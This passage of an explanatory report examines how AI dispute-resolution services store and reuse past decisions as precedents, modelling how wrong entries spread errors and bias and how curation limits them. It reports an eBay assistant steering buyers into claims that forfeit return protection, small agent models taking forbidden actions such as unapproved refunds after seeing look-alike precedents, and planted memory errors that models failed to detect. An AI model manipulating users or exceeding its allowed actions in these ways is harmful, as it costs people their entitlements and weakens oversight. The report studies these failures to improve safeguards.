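# Curating precedents in AI-decided disputes: how stored decisions can fix errors and bias in place, and how review limits the risk

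## How automated decision-makers use stored decisions

A precedent is a past decision that a decision-maker consults when a similar dispute comes up. Courts have used precedents for centuries, and some systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide disputes now do something similar. They keep a searchable store of earlier decisions, called a precedent library, and show the AI model the entries that most resemble the new case. The curator is whoever chooses which decisions go into the library, checks them, and removes the ones that turn out to be wrong. Because many later cases draw on each entry, a single correction or mistake by the curator can affect a large number of decisions.

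Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of a working library of precedents made by AI. The evidence comes instead from experiments with AI agents, content moderation on online platforms, government agencies that decide claims in bulk, and courts. Its relevance to AI precedents ranges from high to very low.

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, some precedents are binding. A lower court must follow a ruling on a point of law from a higher court in the same hierarchy, even if the judge thinks the ruling is mistaken. Other precedents, such as decisions from another country, are only persuasive, so a judge may give them weight but does not have to follow them. A court can also distinguish a binding precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters.

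A private dispute service can choose whether its precedents are binding or merely persuasive. *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)*, an unsigned design sketch that is useful as an illustration but not as evidence, leaves the choice to the rules the parties agreed on. The label may affect an AI model less than it affects a judge. A model told that a precedent is merely persuasive may still follow it nearly every time. The important measure in practice is the "following rate", the share of cases in which the AI decides as the retrieved precedent did because of that precedent. Agreement alone proves little, since the model might have reached the same result anyway. A service can get a better estimate by running the same cases with the precedent, without it, and with one that supports the opposite result, and counting how often the outcome changes.

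The traditional reason for a dispute service to use precedents is fairness, since two customers with the same complaint should get the same result. AI models do not guarantee this, because their answers can change with small changes in wording or from one run to the next. Consistent decisions are also easier to predict, and people who can foresee the result of a dispute are more likely to settle it or avoid it. Another reason is to save money. The design sketch puts the cost of having an AI model process a complex set of documents and write a decision at $0.10 to $10, against $200 to more than $2,000 for a human review. Those figures are rough guesses, but the reasoning does not depend on them. A service can pay for careful human review of one novel dispute, store the result, and reuse it cheaply in every similar dispute afterwards.

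Precedents may also offset a model's own bias. In *CyberJurors*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on real marketplace disputes that human juries had already decided, and found that the models tended to side with buyers. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy differed by 66.5 percentage points between disputes that sellers had won by one vote and those that buyers had won by one vote. The gap was much smaller in a system that combined precedents with a simulated jury, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the precedents.

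### One decision, step by step

Sun and colleagues describe a dispute over a vacuum cleaner that would not charge. The seller had a video of it charging normally before the sale. The buyer complained immediately on delivery, with a video showing the battery at 2% and a flashing indicator light. The human jury sided with the buyer. A service with a precedent library might handle the same dispute as follows, using the sequence in the design sketch.

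The buyer files a claim that states what happened, which rule the seller broke and what remedy the buyer wants. The seller answers, and both upload evidence. The service applies the rules that were in force when the claim opened, even if they change before the claim is decided.

Next comes retrieval, the step in which the system finds the most similar stored decisions and shows them to the model. A common method turns the text of each dispute into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. The system then compares the vector **a** of the new dispute with the vector **b** of each stored decision by their cosine similarity:

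sim(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. The system keeps the best match, or the best few above some minimum score. The score measures how alike the texts are, which is not quite what a lawyer means by a similar case. Two disputes over vacuum cleaners can score high even if one concerns a faulty machine and the other late delivery.

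Suppose the best match is an earlier decision about a cordless drill, in which a complaint made on delivery outweighed the seller's older proof that the drill worked. With the rules, the evidence and this precedent, the model can follow the precedent and order a refund. If the buyer had waited three weeks to complain, the model could distinguish the drill decision, because the fault might have arisen in use. The design sketch also lets the model depart from a precedent if the rule has changed or the earlier decision was wrong. Letting the model decide that an earlier decision was wrong gives it a lot of power in an ordinary case, because it can then overrule stored decisions rather than only interpret them.

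If no stored decision scores high enough, the dispute may raise a question that no precedent answers. The decision would then be precedent-setting, meaning it will guide later cases if it is added to the library. In the design sketch, such cases go to a human automatically.

The model then writes its reasons, citing the evidence for each finding, naming the precedents it used and explaining any departure from them. These reasons may not match what drove its answer, so a curator cannot use them to measure how often the model follows precedent. The losing party still needs them to appeal, and a curator needs them to judge whether the decision should be added to the library.

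Once the time for appeal has passed, the decision can become a candidate precedent, meaning that the service has proposed it for the library but not yet admitted it. Someone removes the names and other identifying details. The remaining entry contains a summary of the facts, the rules applied, the outcome, the reasoning, the date and a note of who or what decided the case. The note matters because the design sketch gives decisions by humans more weight than decisions by AI alone. Once admitted, the decision can be retrieved in the next dispute about a dead battery, and if it is wrong, the new decision may repeat its error.

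### Looking decisions up and training on them

A developer can also train a model on past decisions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until that output resembles the decisions. The finished model then relies on its weights and does not look the decisions up.

A curator can correct a wrong precedent more easily when the model retrieves it from a store than when the model was trained on it. With a store, the record of each case shows which precedent the model received, and the curator can remove a wrong one so that the next case runs without it. Training spreads the influence of each decision across a vast number of weights, so it is hard to tell which old decision influenced a new one, and the dependable way to remove a decision is to retrain the model without it. However, training gives a model a general grasp of how people argue and decide disputes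 in a field, which one retrieved decision cannot provide. A service might sensibly use both.

The most prominent deployed system uses past decisions at least as training data. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private arbitration in the United States, opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It has since added commercial cases. The developers trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *International Arbitration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump. McKinsey, whose AI division built the system with the association, adds that lawyers annotated more than a thousand past cases and that the developers wrote arbitrators' working methods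 into the system's instructions. McKinsey does not say whether the software also looks up individual past awards when a new case arrives. If it does not, the AI Arbitrator has no precedent library in the sense used here, and the closest thing to curation was when staff chose and annotated the training cases.

In the workflow described on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI summarises each side's submissions and the parties check the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, but the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the final award, so the quality of that review matters greatly. Both parties must consent to the process, which is partly why the system had not issued an award by March 2026, as Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported.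 The advertised savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost had already been published by then, so they describe trials rather than decided disputes.

### Experiments, proposals and online marketplaces

CyberJurors is an experimental system with a precedent library. Sun and colleagues collected 6,000 disputes from an e-commerce platform where panels of 17 volunteer jurors vote for the buyer or the seller, and built the library from the roughly 3,000 cases set aside for training. For each case, a language model turned the dispute and the jurors' reasons into general guidelines. When a new dispute arrives, the software retrieves the most similar past case and its guidelines. Seventeen simulated jurors with different personas each receive up to three guidelines, discuss the case for up to three rounds and vote.

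The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time and measured how often the result matched the human verdict on 986 disputes held back for validation. The underlying model alone matched it 54.16% of the time. Written rules, structured reasoning, closer inspection of the evidence and the simulated jury raised this to 70.18%, and adding precedents raised it to 72.52%. The gain from precedents, 2.34 points or about 23 disputes, was the smallest of the five. Precedents helped somewhat in picking the winner but not in judging how close the case was, as they left the simulated vote counts slightly further from the real ones. The experiment ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might gain more or less from precedents.

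A more serious limit of CyberJurors for curators is that all its precedents came from human juries. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when an AI's own decisions, including its mistakes, are stored and shape later ones. Its design does suggest that such mistakes could be hard to remove. When a new case enters the library, the language model sees the guidelines for similar earlier cases as it writes the new ones, so an earlier case can still influence later guidelines after it has been deleted.

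Other libraries exist only as proposals. *Governance by Design* (2026), a plan for institutions to govern AI agents that deal with one another across the internet, calls for a "precedent registry" to keep the interpretation of rules consistent, alongside an appeals procedure and a human panel for escalated cases. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, designs an economy of agents that trade as separate businesses. An independent branch checks their work and passes disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that acts as a court. A blockchain would permanently store the outcome of each ruling. A permanent record is useful for audits, but a precedent library also needs a way to exclude entries from retrieval while they remain on the ledger. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical case study of cross-border payments.

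Only the unsigned design sketch names "precedent curation" as a duty. It assigns this duty to the governing body, which must review precedents for quality and consistency but may not intervene in individual disputes. This separation is incomplete, because withdrawing a precedent can change the result of every pending case that would have followed it.

In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus.ai, a commercial arbitration service with no human decision-maker. They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported that it invented no material but cited two sources that did not support the point. The paper is a sales pitch as well as a test, and hypothetical disputes leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* also reported that it is doubtful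 whether American courts would enforce an award that no human had signed.

One would expect online marketplaces to make many automated decisions. Morton (2026), in *eBay's New AI Return Assistant Steers INAD Claims Toward Buyer Remorse*, reports that eBay's assistant steers buyers whose item was "not as described" towards saying that they changed their minds, which can lose them their return protection. If so, software is influencing results before anyone formally decides a dispute. Above the Law's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* says that eBay has long resolved disputes with an AI bot, but a passing mention is weak support for such a large claim. Neither source shows that eBay keeps a precedent library. On 4 December, the newest entrant, Resolution.inc (2026), announced a platform for businesses, customers and AI agents. It works by mutual agreement and mediation, so it produces settlements,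 which make poor precedents because nobody has ruled on who was right.

### An invented service for the worked examples

No working library has published its figures, so the calculations below use an invented service that decides payment disputes over undelivered goods, faulty goods and double charges. Every number in the table is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
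|---|---|
| Disputes decided per year | 50,000 |
| Candidate precedents per year, all from novel cases | 500 |
| Precedents retrieved per later case | 1 |
| AI error rate in ordinary cases, deciding without a precedent | 5% |
| AI error rate in novel cases | 15% |
| Following rate | 80% |

If the service admits every candidate, it adds 500 precedents a year and makes 50,000 retrievals a year, so each precedent guides about 100 cases on average (50,000 / 500). In a steady state, the total is still about 100 if precedents stay in the library for several years, because each comes up less often per year but for more years. If the AI follows precedents 80% of the time, the precedent determines the result in about 80 of those cases, and the AI decides the other 20 on the evidence and the rules. In a real library, a few precedents on common complaints would probably come up thousands of times and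 many others never.

The 5% error rate may be too low. The full CyberJurors system disagreed with the human jury in about 27% of cases, but those disputes involved photographs, videos and close votes. Many payment disputes are simpler. The higher error rate for novel cases reflects the lack of an earlier decision to rely on.

Leaving aside any effect of precedents, the AI would get 2,475 of the 49,500 ordinary cases and 75 of the 500 novel ones wrong each year, or 2,550 in all. The 75 are only about 3% of the mistakes, but they are the ones that enter the library if nobody checks the candidates.

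## How a wrong decision spreads to later cases

In the invented service, an AI that decides each ordinary dispute afresh gets 5% of them wrong. A precedent library can push that figure up or down. Write *f* for the following rate, *q* for the library error rate (the share of precedents that are wrong) and *e* for the AI's ordinary error rate. In a share *f* of cases the AI does what the precedent did, so it errs whenever the precedent is wrong. In the remaining cases it decides for itself and errs at its ordinary rate. Together:

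total error rate = f × q + (1 − f) × e

Compared with having no library, a library changes the error rate by f × (q − e). It therefore reduces errors if its precedents are more accurate than the AI's ordinary decisions, and adds errors if they are less accurate. How often the AI follows precedents affects only the size of the change. The table gives the number of wrong decisions a year, assuming for simplicity that all 50,000 disputes have a precedent to retrieve.

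| Following rate | 1% of precedents wrong | 5% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 1,700 | 2,500 | 4,500 |
| 80% | 900 | 2,500 | 6,500 |
| 100% | 500 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

The right-hand column applies to a service that admits every candidate. Its precedents all come from novel cases, where the AI errs 15% of the time, so 75 of the 500 are wrong. At a following rate of 80%, the library raises the number of wrong decisions from 2,500 to 6,500. If the curator found and corrected 70 of those 75 precedents, the total would fall to 900. Each correction would prevent about 80 errors a year, whereas correcting an ordinary decision fixes only one.

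### How scattered mistakes become bias

When 5% of a library's precedents are wrong, the service's mistakes fall mostly on the people whose cases those precedents guide. This harm is easy to miss because the service still makes 2,500 mistakes a year. The 25 wrong precedents guide about 2,500 cases. The AI follows them in 2,000 of those cases and gets every one wrong. It decides the other 500 for itself and gets 25 wrong. That makes 2,025 errors in 2,500 cases, an error rate of 81%. The other 47,500 cases contain only 475 errors, a rate of 1%.

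Suppose one of the 25 held that a courier's scan at the entrance to a building proves delivery to a flat inside. Without a library, a buyer whose parcel went missing from the lobby would have the same 5% risk of a wrong decision as anyone else. With the library, honest buyers with that complaint would lose about four times in five, while most other users would get better decisions. People who live in flats would have good grounds to call the service biased, but an audit that checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem because the overall error rate would not have changed.

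Concentrating mistakes in a few precedents also makes them more likely to favour one side by chance. Suppose each mistake is equally likely to favour the buyer or the seller. Among 2,500 independent mistakes, the typical gap between the two sides (one standard deviation) is √2,500, or 50 decisions. Among 25 wrong precedents, the typical gap is √25, or 5 precedents. Each wrong precedent produces about 80 wrong decisions, so the gap is about 400 decisions. A biased model, like the one Sun and colleagues found to favour buyers in marketplace disputes, would add a systematic bias to this chance imbalance.

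### How often AI models follow what they are shown

The 80% following rate is an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement comes from *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 65 refund, warranty and claim requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including those of Airbnb, eBay and Best Buy. All were close calls that the main test model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes refused. The researchers showed the model each request beside three nearly identical past cases and changed only the recorded outcomes.

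DeepSeek approved 39.1 percentage points more often when the past cases were recorded as approvals than when the same cases were recorded as denials. If a model copies the recorded outcome in some share of cases and ignores it in the rest, this difference equals that share, so the estimate is about 39%. The estimate rose to 71% when a keyword search picked the three past cases from a store of 780, and fell to 25% when the store held no near-copies of the request. In a separate test, warning the model that past decisions might be wrong only cut the effect from 39.0 points to 21.8, so a curator cannot rely on a disclaimer to neutralise bad entries.

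The pull towards the recorded outcome varied widely among the other models. It was 28.2 points in Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 in GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 in Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Yao and colleagues detected none in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. When they reversed every outcome in the store, DeepSeek's decisions moved 24.9 points towards the wrong outcomes, but they detected no shift in the decisions of Opus or Sol.

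The strongest models may still be vulnerable to bad precedents if a service instructs them to follow earlier decisions. In this experiment, the instructions were to decide by the written criteria, and a capable model can do that by ignoring earlier cases. A model that ignores precedents also gets no benefit from good ones, as the top row of the table shows.

Two experiments by the law professor Eric Posner and the researcher Shivam Saran suggest that strong models follow the governing law more faithfully than human judges do. In *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The precedent favoured upholding the conviction in half the versions and reversing it in the other half, and the defendant was sympathetic in only some of them.

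When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o did so in 49 of 50 runs, 33 percentage points more often than the judges. When the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction only about 22 points less often than in those runs, and did not differ significantly from the judges. The near-perfect score is therefore partly due to a general lean towards upholding convictions, which Posner and Saran also suspected. Still, the precedent had a clear effect on GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not, whereas the defendant's character had a clear effect on the judges' decisions and the precedent did not.

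*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports a more striking result from a routine car accident case, in which the question was which state's law governed the damages. Kansas law capped pain and suffering damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law allowed the full $750,000. Some versions of the case applied a fixed rule that selected the law of the state where the accident happened. Others applied a looser standard, and two state supreme court precedents suggested that it selected the law of the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 reached the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges who had taken the same test did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, and two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, scored 50%.

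The judges' low score may partly reflect deliberate choices. They applied the cap in 31% of cases when the law called for it in 46%, which suggests that some of them were avoiding a result they considered unjust to a badly injured plaintiff. Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure was a mistake, because the looser standard leaves room for judgement. A judge who resists an unfair result may stop a wrong precedent from spreading, but a model that always follows its instructions applies a wrong precedent as reliably as a right one. That puts the service in the bottom row of the table, with 500 errors a year if the curator does well and 7,500 if nobody checks.

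### What stored mistakes did to AI agents

The formula assumes that the library's error rate stays constant. But if a service also stores ordinary decisions as precedents, a mistake in one can be repeated in later decisions, which are then stored too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop in three AI agents that store their past work and retrieve similar examples for each new task. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records (2,392 tasks), AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds (2,000 tasks), and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networks of connected devices (1,200 tasks). The agents mostly used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

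Each agent began with 100 to 180 examples and ran under four storage rules. The first added nothing to the starting set. The second stored every completed task. The third stored only work that an AI judge approved. The fourth, a stand-in for a careful human reviewer, stored only work that matched the correct answer or, in driving tasks, came close enough to the correct path.

| Success rate | Fixed starting set | Store everything | AI filter | Strict filter |
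|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| AgentDriver | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| CIC-IoT Agent | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

All three agents performed worst when they stored everything and best with the strict filter. EHRAgent did best with 1,012 stored entries and worst with 2,411, so a larger store did not in itself improve performance. Compared with keeping the fixed set and storing nothing new, the AI filter nearly doubled EHRAgent's success rate but made AgentDriver perform worse.

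Xiong and colleagues attributed these results to "experience-following", the tendency of an agent's answer to resemble the stored answer more when the new task resembles the retrieved one more. As a store grows, the agent finds closer matches and copies them more closely, which helps if the stored answers are right. This tendency also explains how the strict filter could beat a small set of accurate examples, since it offered closer matches of similar quality.

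To see how much of the damage came from stored mistakes, the researchers reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the correct one. The gap between the real and corrected runs widened over time when the agent stored everything or used the AI filter. With the strict filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent outperformed the corrected version. In another test, they added random errors to the starting examples, and performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks even though nothing new entered the store.

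A widening gap is worse than simple copying would produce. Suppose the invented service replaced its whole library each year with decisions the AI had made by consulting the old one. By the formula, a library error rate of 15% would become 13% after one year, 11.4% after two and 10.1% after three, falling slowly towards the AI's ordinary 5%. One likely reason for the difference is that a driving plan can be slightly wrong, so each new plan can inherit an old deviation and add its own. The size of an award or the wording of a rule can drift in the same way, though a verdict for the buyer or the seller cannot.

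Xiong and colleagues also tested three ways of deleting entries. The first deleted entries that the agent had rarely retrieved, which shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and usually lowered accuracy by less than two points. The second deleted entries that the agent had used several times with poor results. When the strict check was used to score those results, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% for EHRAgent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the CIC-IoT Agent, and AgentDriver improved a little. When the AI scored them, AgentDriver lost 3 points and the CIC-IoT Agent lost more than 7, because good examples were sometimes deleted. The third method combined the two rules. With the strict check, it kept EHRAgent's accuracy at 42.9% with only 248 entries.

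None of the tasks in these experiments was a legal dispute. The model is old and small, although tests of AgentDriver with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same trends. The strict filter also relied on an answer key, which no curator has for a contested claim. The results are good evidence for the direction of the effect, but a poor basis for estimating its size in a precedent library.

More recent work shows that the problem persists in newer models, though its severity depends heavily on the model. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested ExpeL, a method that distils past tasks into general rules and stores them. Compared with a plain agent on simulated household tasks, ExpeL cut the success rate of Llama 4 Scout from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised that of Gemma 4 31B from 72.7% to 96.7%. The paper also points out that deleting a bad rule does not repair the records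 the agent produced while following it, so the agent can later derive the same rule from those records.

Stored mistakes are hard to spot from the decisions that rely on them. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors in an AI agent's memory. Distorted records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. When asked to diagnose the fault without being told that the answer was wrong, the model found no problem in two thirds of these cases. In a dispute service, a decision based on a wrong precedent would likewise look well supported, and the losing party would have to challenge the precedent itself to win an appeal.

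### Correct precedents that mislead

A correct stored decision can also lead to a wrong one. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an AI agent solved every time without memory but failed with it. An AI judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of the failures. In the others, the agent misused a valid item, applied it where it did not belong, or overlooked a better one.

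*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect in 13 models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Each model worked through a queue of ten requests to delete files, approve refunds or remove software packages. In the refund queue, refunds above a limit needed a manager's approval. The third request was above the limit but had the approval, so the model was right to grant it. The seventh looked much the same but had no approval, so the model should have withheld the refund. A comparison queue was identical except that the third request was for an ordinary refund.

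One correct decision made many models more likely to take a forbidden action. The worst affected, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, avoided the action in 94.5% of runs after an ordinary request but in only 47.1% after the look-alike. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 99.5% to 76.6%, while others barely changed, such as Seed-OSS-36B, which went from 100% to 99.7%. Newer models were no safer as a group, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning itself dates from August 2026.

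Tian and colleagues then edited the record so that the models appeared to have skipped the look-alike. This made them more likely to skip the forbidden item too, which suggests that they were repeating their earlier action instead of checking for the approval. Writing each item's status beside it, for example whether a legal hold on a file was still active, removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. The researchers acknowledge that this gives the model the answer. A dispute service cannot do the same, because the status is what the parties are arguing about. It can make each precedent state the fact that decided it, such as the manager's signature, so that the model can check for it in the new case, but nobody has shown how much that would help.

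The precedents in this experiment were the model's own decisions from the same session, and the main tests switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Larger models that retrieve cases from a library may be less prone to the error, but they have a different weakness. Yao and colleagues also showed models past cases with the outcomes removed. In all six Claude and GPT models, including the largest, strong past claims made the new claim less likely to succeed than weak ones did, by 13 to 41 points. For example, a guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seems to have a minor complaint compared with a guest who had no running water at all, so a similar case can push a model in either direction.

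*Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World* (Callander and Clark, 2017) describes how human judges must settle a dispute and use its facts to state a rule for later courts. A single case leaves much of that rule's scope open, so an AI model that retrieves only one precedent has little basis for determining how far it applies.

The effect on the invented service could be large. Suppose that in 5% of cases the retrieved precedent is correct but does not fit the new dispute, and that the AI follows it as often as any other. Even with only 1% of precedents wrong, the total error rate becomes

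0.8 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0576

or 2,880 errors a year, more than the 2,500 without a library. A curator who checks only whether each entry was rightly decided could run an almost flawless library and still make decisions worse.

### How early decisions lock in

A wrong precedent is easier to notice when deciders judge each dispute independently, because some of their decisions will contradict it. Following precedent reduces the number of such decisions. In the extreme, this leads to what economists call an information cascade, in which people who observe others make the same choice regardless of their own information (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*). The idea owes much to *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), which used it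 to explain why whole populations can settle on the same mistaken behaviour even though each person acts sensibly.

Suppose several judges face the same question in turn. Each forms a private view that has a 70% chance of being right, and sees how the earlier judges ruled but not why. The first judge follows her own view. The second does the same if he agrees with her. If he disagrees, the two views are equally likely to be right, and we can assume he follows his own. So both rulings reveal what the judges thought.

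If the first two rulings agree, the third judge follows them even if she privately disagrees, because their two views outweigh her one. Later judges therefore can't infer her own view from her ruling, so each of them is in the same position she was. If the first two rulings disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair.

A pair of judges is right together with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and wrong together with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The chance that the series locks onto the wrong answer is therefore

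0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%

This error rate is lower than the 30% of a judge deciding alone, so it is sensible for each judge to copy. But if 101 judges voted without seeing one another's rulings, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In the cascade, the hundredth ruling adds no information to the first few, although a long line of unanimous rulings looks like overwhelming support.

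Economists have applied the same reasoning to courts. Daughety and Reinganum's *Stampede to Judgment* (1999) models appeals courts of equal rank that do not bind one another but treat one another's rulings as evidence of what the law is. Later courts rely increasingly on earlier rulings instead of their own reading, and they can all adopt an interpretation that a supreme court would reject. The courts in the model were free to disagree, so a service may not limit the damage from a wrong decision just by calling its precedents persuasive. Talley's *Precedential Cascades* (1999) notes another criticism of judge-made law, that the people who litigate important questions may not be representative of everyone the answer affects. Judges may then base a rule on unusual disputes, and a curator who selects precedents from unusual disputes runs the same risk.

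Unlike the simple model, a precedent library can show the reasons for a decision as well as its outcome, so a later decider who sees that an early ruling rested on weak evidence can give it less weight. Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that a small amount of new public information can overturn a settled pattern, because the pattern is based on so little information. One careful, visible correction by the curator could therefore redirect a long line of later decisions, whether the correction is right or wrong.

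### Does the law correct itself when one model decides?

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) presents a more optimistic theory of precedent. In its model, appeals judges are biased, and they can distinguish a precedent they dislike if they make the effort to identify a fact that the earlier decision did not consider. For example, one judge might hold a seller liable for any fault in a product, and a later judge who is more sympathetic to sellers might limit this to faults that existed at delivery. Each judge is pursuing a personal agenda, but the new distinction makes the law more precise, and over many cases the opposing biases tend to cancel out. In the model, the law therefore improves on average, even though no judge is trying to improve it.

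Real judges seem to keep some of the freedom that this theory requires. Lindquist and Cross (2005) found that as precedents on a question accumulate, they eventually play a smaller role, and judges become relatively freer to follow their ideological preferences. A judge with a hundred precedents can choose among them. The AI agents that Xiong and colleagues tested instead followed their memory more closely as it grew, because retrieval kept finding closer matches. If a system retrieves only the best match, the model has no other precedents to consider.

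The part of the theory that relies on biases cancelling out fails if one model decides every case. A model that favours buyers will do so both when it sets a precedent and when it later considers whether to distinguish that precedent. Running the model many times does not add judges with different biases. Posner and Saran accept this about their own experiment, comparing repeated runs to asking the same person again and again.

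In novel cases the AI is right 85% of the time. If different runs made their mistakes independently, the chance of a cascade locking onto a wrong answer would be 0.0225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 3%. If every run made the same mistake, the second decision would add no information to the first, and the chance would stay at 15%. Real runs of one model fall somewhere in between because small changes in wording can change the answer, but repeated runs won't correct a mistake they all make.

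The other part of the theory is more plausible. A single model can still notice a fact that an earlier decision overlooked and distinguish the precedent on that ground, so the library could become more precise even if it did not become less biased. A service could also add some variety by using models from different developers, whose responses to the same precedents differed greatly in the experiments by Yao and colleagues. Models trained on similar text may share many errors, so this is probably a weaker safeguard than a bench of human judges with different politics and careers. Replacing the model every year or so would have a similar benefit, because the new model might disagree with the old one's precedents.

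None of this helps unless the library stores decisions that contradict its precedents. When a common-law court distinguishes a precedent, its opinion becomes a precedent too, and later judges can read the two together. In the hypothetical service, the AI retrieves a wrong precedent in about 100 cases a year. It decides about 20 of those cases independently and gets 19 right. Those 19 decisions contradict the precedent, but the service adds only decisions from novel cases to the library, so it archives them and retrieves the wrong precedent again in the next similar dispute. To correct the library as the courts correct their precedents, the curator would have to collect those 19 decisions and compare them with the wrong precedent.

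## Choosing which decisions become precedents

A service should admit a candidate precedent only if the candidate is less likely to be wrong than the AI would be without it. In the invented service, a typical precedent determines the result in about 80 later cases, and the AI would get 4 of those wrong without it. A candidate with a 15% chance of being wrong would cause 12 errors on average, so admitting it unchecked would add 8 errors. A candidate with a 1% chance of being wrong would cause about 1 error, so admitting it would prevent about 3.

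Because nobody can measure that chance from a single decision, the curator has to rely on indirect signs, such as the kind of case, the quality of the reasons, and whether other decision-makers independently reach the same answer.

### What to admit and what to leave out

The unsigned sketch *AI-enabled dispute resolution system (n-party adjudication)* would admit a decision as a precedent if it interprets a rule in a new context, will affect future disputes, and gives reasons good enough to publish. The first criterion keeps the library small. A fifth decision about a drill that arrived broken gives the AI no new guidance, although the curator should keep it in the archive as evidence about whether the first decision was right.

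The service can search its archive for similar disputes to estimate how often a question will recur. A correct precedent prevents about 200 errors if it is used 5,000 times but less than one if it is used 10 times, so careful review is worthwhile only for common questions.

Sound reasons identify the fact that decided the case and answer the losing side's best argument. They are necessary, but they are weak evidence that the result is correct, because AI models can write fluent reasons for wrong answers.

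The design sketch excludes default judgments, in which one party never responded, and disputes that settled before a decision. A buyer who wins by default may have had very little evidence, and if the AI later retrieved that case, it could treat that amount as enough. Contested cases can have a milder version of this problem. If a seller uploads detailed courier records and the buyer writes only two sentences, the seller may deserve to win, but the next buyer may have stronger evidence, such as a doorbell video. A simple test is whether the losing party contested the point that decided the case and had the means to do so.

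The sketch also allows a rule that lets parties ask to keep their decision out of the library. A company with many disputes could then keep out the cases it lost, so removing identifying details is usually a better way to protect privacy.

### What to store with each decision

A stored outcome can cause errors if it doesn't record where it applies. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) gives the example of AI agents that label sensors in heating and cooling equipment. A fictional manufacturer uses the name DISCH-T for a sensor that measures mixed air on its air handlers and for one that measures supply air on its fan coil units. An agent that retrieved the air handler label without the equipment type would mislabel the fan coil sensor.

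Akhtar and Freeman would also require each record to include the versions of the model and its instructions, the name of the reviewer, and a reason for every change the reviewer made. They point out that a one-click approval leaves no trace of what the reviewer checked. Adapted to a dispute service, the record for the cordless drill decision might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a seller's earlier test outweigh a fault reported on delivery? |
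| Decisive facts | The buyer reported the fault on the day of delivery, with a video. The seller's test was done before shipping. |
| Rule applied | Goods must work on arrival (version 3 of the rules) |
| Limits of the holding | Does not cover faults reported later or signs of misuse |
| Evidence | Both sides submitted evidence and contested the cause of the fault |
| Decided by | Model, version, instructions, and any precedents it retrieved |
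| Checked by | Reviewer's name, what they checked and what they changed |
| Status | Provisional, with one confirming decision |

The limits of the holding deserve the most care, because the AI uses them to decide when to distinguish the precedent. The list of retrieved precedents shows whether the model reached its answer independently or copied it from an earlier decision. The version numbers let the curator find every entry that came from a model with a known fault.

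### The danger of building a rule from one case

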